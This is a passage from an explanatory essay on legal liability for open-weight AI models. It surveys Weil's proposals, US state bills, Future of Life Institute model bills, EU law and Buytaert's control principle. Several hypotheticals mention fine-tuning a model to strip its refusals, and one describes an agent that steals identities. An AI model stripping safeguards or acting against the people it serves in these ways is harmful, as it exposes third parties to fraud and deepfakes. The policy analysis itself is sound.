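The cost of insuring an open release would depend on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a policy for the first example would have to cover $200 million of expected harm, four times what the release earns. Under negligence, the insurer would pay only when a court found the developer careless. If those cases accounted for 5% of the expected harm, the expected payout would be $10 million, which the developer could afford.

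A university or charity that earns nothing from its release would need somebody to pay the premium. A government could pay it as a form of the subsidy Weil favours, leaving the insurer to judge the risk. Without such help, perhaps only rich companies could afford open release, which would defeat one of its purposes. The developer would also need to buy many years of cover in advance, because published copies stay in use even if the insurer withdraws cover, whereas a closed model can be switched off.

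Hyperdimensional suggests that collective insurance, like the scheme for American nuclear power, might eventually cover catastrophic AI risks. Weil rejects the nuclear model because it caps what companies owe. He argues that developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes because nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, whereas regulators know how to make a reactor safe.

### Exemptions for open developers

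Weil's test applies only to whether a careful developer should be liable, and never relieves a careless one of liability. It is therefore compatible with Choi's argument against immunity, which accepts that giving code or models to the public can be generous and very useful.

Atkinson, a former in-house lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes open models, would allow a narrow exemption for research. The developer would have to be a nonprofit whose main purpose is science. It could release its work only to verified researchers, for non-commercial use, under licences that require anyone who adapts the work to share the result on the same terms. Other developers could ask a democratic body for an exemption. Atkinson is concerned mostly with copyright, privacy and contract law, but the same conditions could limit liability for misuse. They would preserve some of the scientific value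 of openness and keep the models from most criminals. But the public could no longer download the models, so the weights would not be open in the usual sense. Atkinson accepts that his approach could make open development prohibitively expensive.

The European Union exempts some open software from strict liability without weighing its benefits. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a supplier can be liable for a defect even if it was careful. The directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, but not free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A company that builds exempt software into a commercial product can be liable for a defect in that software, but the original developer is not liable under the directive. Victims can still bring fault-based claims under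 national law.

Many open-weight models may not qualify for this exemption. Some licences forbid certain uses, which may mean the model is not free and open-source software. It is also unclear how courts will treat a company that gives weights away to attract customers to a paid service. Even where the exemption clearly applies, it can produce the opposite result to Weil's test. A group of volunteers could publish a very dangerous model without facing strict liability, while a company that published a safer and more useful one as part of its business could be strictly liable for a defect. The European rule is easier to apply, though, because a court needs to know only how the developer supplied the model, not how much its benefits are worth.

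## Assigning responsibility when others have modified the model

When a developer keeps its weights private and sells access through an interface, the companies involved can divide the cost of a harm fairly easily. In the cloned-voice scam calls that Labenz tested, for example, one company might supply the model and another connect it to the telephone network. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Weil suggests joint and several liability as a possible default, so the victim could collect the whole award from any liable company. A company that pays more than its share can then sue the others for the difference, which lawyers call contribution. The companies can also agree beforehand on how to divide the cost, because the developer has a contract with the calling service and the calling service has one with its customers. Weil expects them to work out who can best bear the risk.

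A developer that publishes weights usually doesn't deal with the people who alter them or build on them. It could write a licence that requires downloaders to reimburse it for lawsuits, but it would have to find them to collect, and someone who gets an altered copy from a stranger may never see the licence. Weil therefore thinks the choice of legal rule matters more for open weights than for closed models.

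### Finding the step that created the risk

Weil would have the court identify whoever increased risk the most, and he suggests comparing what each party added. A step is a commodity if anyone could have done it or used a readily available substitute. A step is distinctive if it creates something new that makes harm significantly more likely. He allows that one chain of steps may include several distinctive ones.

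Suppose a developer publishes an image model that refuses to depict real people. A hobbyist fine-tunes it to remove the refusals and uploads the result. A small company builds an app on the altered copy, and one of its users makes a fake video of a celebrity, who loses an endorsement deal. Labenz asked Weil about a version of this case without the app.

The celebrity first needs to show a legal wrong. Ordinary negligence does not cover lost income of this kind, so Weil treats the case as defamation, which roughly means publishing a damaging falsehood about someone. He isn't sure the user would be liable even for defamation, because courts might protect the video as speech. If the user did nothing unlawful, probably no one else is liable either.

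If the video is defamatory, the user is the obvious person to pay. The other three are harder to rank. Removing refusals is cheap and many people do it, so the hobbyist's step looks like a commodity, even if it was deliberate. That shifts attention to the base model. If it was the first free model that could produce convincing video of real people, its release was the distinctive step. If a dozen others would have done as well, the release was a commodity too, and the app may matter most. An app that turns a skilled editor's job into one click adds a lot of risk, particularly if the company advertises it for celebrity fakes. Labenz's instinct about the scam calls was similarly to put most of the responsibility on the company that set up the calling system and less on the supplier of the model.

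Weil left courts to decide case by case how to divide responsibility. He offered no fixed shares and did not rank the parties, saying he lacked the technical knowledge to rank them.

Weil's test works poorly once several comparable models are available, because each developer can call its own release a commodity by pointing to the others, even though together they made the fakes easy to produce. Labenz asked how much it should matter whether a model has ten competitors, or whether one of them is already open. Weil responded by discussing contracts and safeguards, which didn't answer the question. A court could judge each release by what was available at the time. The first developer would then carry most of the liability and later ones very little, which would give every developer a reason to wait for another to release first.

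Who can pay may also matter more than how the court divides responsibility. Suppose a court awards the celebrity $1 million and holds the user 50% responsible, the hobbyist 10%, and the app company and the developer 20% each. The user has no money and nobody can identify the hobbyist. If each party owes only its own share, the celebrity recovers at most $400,000. Under joint and several liability, the celebrity can collect the full $1 million from the developer, which can then seek part of it from the app company. If those two split the user's and hobbyist's shares equally, each pays $500,000. If the app company is bankrupt, the developer pays everything. A developer that is 20% responsible could therefore pay anywhere from $200,000 to the full award. Weil has not said whether he would keep joint and several liability for open weights.

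### The Rhode Island and New York bills

The bills that Weil helped draft avoid much of this difficulty by covering fewer harms. State senator Victoria Gu sponsored the Rhode Island bill, S 358, in 2025. Its House companion is H 5224, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025). In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores introduced A 8833, the *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

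Both states' bills would make a developer strictly liable to a non-user injured by a model's conduct if that conduct would be negligence, an intentional tort (a deliberate civil wrong, such as fraud) or a crime had "an adult human of sound mind" done it. Because many of these wrongs depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, courts would presume that the model had the necessary state of mind if a person acting the same way would have had it. The developer could try to rebut this presumption. The developer would also have a defence if the model met the standard of care for humans who do the same job.

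A further condition would decide many open-weight cases. The developer is not strictly liable if the user, or anyone who fine-tuned the model, built software around it or otherwise modified it, intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. Suppose someone fine-tunes an open model to run a holiday-rental business, and the resulting agent steals identities. If neither the fine-tuner nor the user could reasonably have anticipated this, the original developer is liable even if it took every precaution.

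If the fine-tuner had also removed the model's refusals, the developer would argue that anyone who does that can anticipate crime. If the court agreed, the victim would have to rely on existing law, perhaps to sue someone nobody can find. The condition therefore tends to favour developers who publish weights, because many people can modify a published model, and each of them might have anticipated the harm.

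The bills exclude deliberate misuse, so they add nothing to the liability at the center of most of the debate about open weights. Gu said in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025) that the bill "narrowly focuses on accidental harms from AI". The bills also exclude defamation, which would be a second problem for the celebrity in the deepfake case.

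Weil favours liability for misuse and suspects that negligence is too weak a standard for it. After the fight over SB 1047, he and the legislators left liability for misuse out because he thought a rule about unintended harm would be easier to defend.

The bills differ on when a fine-tuner becomes the developer. New York's applies to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train, and it treats whoever did the initial training as the developer. The 2025 Rhode Island bill used the same threshold, but a fine-tuner could become the developer by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million. The original developer remained responsible for copies that others had fine-tuned for up to $1 million. The text doesn't make clear who is responsible for a copy that someone fine-tuned for $5 million. Models small enough to run on a laptop,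 the most common kind among the uncensored copies that 10a Labs counted, fall far below either state's threshold.

A new version, H 8052, dropped the thresholds. Under the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model is a developer, so a student who adapts a small model at home could be strictly liable for what it does. The new version also protects injured users. The original developer now has a harder time escaping liability, because it is no longer enough that a modifier could foresee the harm. The modifier must have intended the conduct or caused it through negligence. The bill does not explain how a base developer and a careful fine-tuner should share the cost when both are liable.

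None of these bills has become law. A Rhode Island committee held H 8052 for further study in March 2026 (BillTrack50, *RI H8052*, 2026), and *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI* (Castro, 2026) lists it among the session's failures. New York's A 8833 was referred to the Assembly's science and technology committee in January 2026, the last action recorded in BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025).

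Weil said in 2025 that the technology industry had raised only generic objections about innovation, but at least one business group had been more specific. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) opposed H 5224 partly on the ground that the original developer has "little to no visibility or control" over how a deployer uses its model. This is especially true of open-weight models, although their developers lack control because they chose to publish the weights.

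### Proposals that put more on the original developer

Two model bills from July 2026 would make it much harder for developers to avoid liability by blaming someone else's changes. One is the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wrote for state legislatures. It would class frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A developer could escape liability by proving that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. But the bill does not count routine fine-tuning as a substantial alteration, or any change that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". Developers know that people modify open-weight models to stop them refusing requests, so this defence would rarely help them.

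The victim would still have to prove that the model was defective, which depends partly on whether its safeguards were reasonably robust against removal by fine-tuning. No developer can yet rely on such safeguards, so a court might have to decide whether publishing a model without them makes it defective. Weil expects judges to avoid a similar question in negligence cases.

Under the bill, developers, distributors and deployers would be jointly and severally liable if their conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. The bill also voids contracts that require other companies in the chain to reimburse a frontier developer. Weil relies on contracts to divide liability for closed models, but the Future of Life Institute argues that developers use them to push costs onto companies with little ability to test the model or make it safe. If so, the contracts may put the risk on whoever has the least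 bargaining power, and Weil is too optimistic in expecting companies to divide it sensibly.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) covers disasters that cause, for example, at least 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage. A frontier developer that releases weights would be strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe involving a copy or derived model within five years of release. The bill makes no exception for misuse and, unlike Weil's threshold test, requires no comparison of risks with benefits. People may use a model for longer than five years, but a fixed period would make the risk easier for insurers to price.

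The table compares how the bills would treat two harms involving a copy that someone has modified.

| Bill | A user deliberately causes harm | An agent causes harm that no user or modifier intended or could have foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island General Assembly, 2025 | No new liability | Original developer strictly liable, or the fine-tuner if it spent enough |
| New York State Assembly, 2025 | No new liability | Original developer strictly liable |
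| Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026 | No new liability | Anyone who trained or fine-tuned the model can be strictly liable |
| Future of Life Institute, product bill | Developer liable if the model was defective | Developer liable if the model was defective |
| Future of Life Institute, catastrophe bill | Developer strictly liable if the harm was catastrophic and foreseeable to it | Developer strictly liable if the harm was catastrophic and foreseeable to it |

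Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). In November 2026, three House members, one of them a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes required safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, but does not mention modified models or compensation for victims.

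Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This resembles Weil's strict liability for alignment failures. For open weights, much would depend on whose intentions count, because someone could fine-tune a model to commit fraud that its developer did not intend.

### Responsibility according to control

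Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web-publishing software Drupal, wrote the July 2026 essay on dri.es that ties responsibility to control. It covers developers, users and the companies between them. A site that hosts the weights is responsible for checking the files and for what it tells people about a model's origin. The company that builds a product is responsible for which data and tools the model can access and which actions need a person's approval. Buytaert compares this with Drupal, which is not responsible when somebody runs a fraudulent website on its code but controls how it handles security flaws.

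In the deepfake case, this principle puts most of the responsibility on the user and the app company, who could still have prevented the video. Weil's test might put more of it on the developer, if the base model was the distinctive step. Courts would probably find control easier to establish than distinctiveness, because they wouldn't have to compare the model with all its substitutes. But reducing a developer's liability because it has no control after release would reward it for giving up control.

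Buytaert partly answers this objection by holding developers responsible for the decision to release a model. He would also let governments block a release in exceptional cases, but only if the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do, and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Weil makes a similar comparison when he asks about commodities, but he uses it to decide who pays after a release rather than whether to block it.

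### How far back a claim can reach

Even a developer that took the distinctive step is liable only for harms that the law connects closely enough to that step. The two Llama 4 cases in Weil's Lawfare essay fall on opposite sides of this limit. In the bioweapon case, terrorists build the weapon with a modified copy of Meta's model. In the race case, Chinese laboratories learn from the release, and OpenAI rushes to release a harmful system to stay ahead.

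Weil thinks Meta could plausibly lose the bioweapon case. Meta would argue that the terrorists' deliberate crime breaks the causal link. But the terrorists used Meta's own model, and a court could find that the risk of this sort of misuse made the release dangerous. In the interview, Weil says that strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities is similarly limited to harms of the kind that make the activity abnormally dangerous.

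The race case is much harder to prove. The victim would have to show that the Chinese laboratories learned something important from Llama 4, that OpenAI would otherwise have taken more care, and that the extra care would have prevented the injury. Even then, Weil thinks proximate cause would be missing. The Chinese laboratories and OpenAI made their own decisions after Meta's release, and another company's product caused the harm. A rule loose enough to allow a claim against Meta might also make anyone who published useful AI research liable.

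The victim could still sue OpenAI. If the harm came from an alignment failure, Weil's strict liability would make OpenAI pay, which would give it a reason not to hurry. This closes only part of the gap, because Meta would pay nothing for adding to the pressure and OpenAI could not compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe. Weil therefore suggests some direct regulation of open release, though he does not describe the rules. Testing whether a model helps people make weapons would not be enough, because the danger in the race case comes from what competitors learn.

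### Collecting from foreign developers

Some victims could prove causation and still collect nothing because the developer is abroad. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. An American court might find its developer liable, but the judgment would be worth little if the developer had no assets in the United States and Chinese courts refused to enforce it. Weil suggests a treaty requiring countries, particularly the United States and China, to enforce each other's tort judgments, though he concedes it may not be feasible.

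The victim could instead sue in China. Weil looked briefly into Chinese law before the Cognitive Revolution interview and found broadly similar rules on negligence and products liability. But Chinese courts tend to award less for pain and suffering, and victims have more trouble finding a lawyer who will work for a share of the award.

A victim might have more success suing an American company further along the supply chain. Under Rhode Island's H 8052, a company that fine-tuned the Chinese model would itself be a developer. The Future of Life Institute's product bill could make an American host or app company pay the full award if the model was defective and the company's conduct was a proximate cause. These rules would give American companies a reason to check foreign models before adopting them. They would not help against a criminal who downloads the weights directly and runs the model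 at home.

Unequal enforcement could also change which models people use. Amazon, which publishes the leading American open model, has plenty of assets that a court could seize. If liability led Amazon to stop publishing, users could switch to a more capable Chinese model whose developer is harder to sue, and victims might be no safer. In 2025, Weil responded to general worries about China by arguing that the United States had a significant lead at the frontier and that export controls would probably widen it. That argument is weaker for open weights, because the best Chinese open model is already ahead of the best American one.
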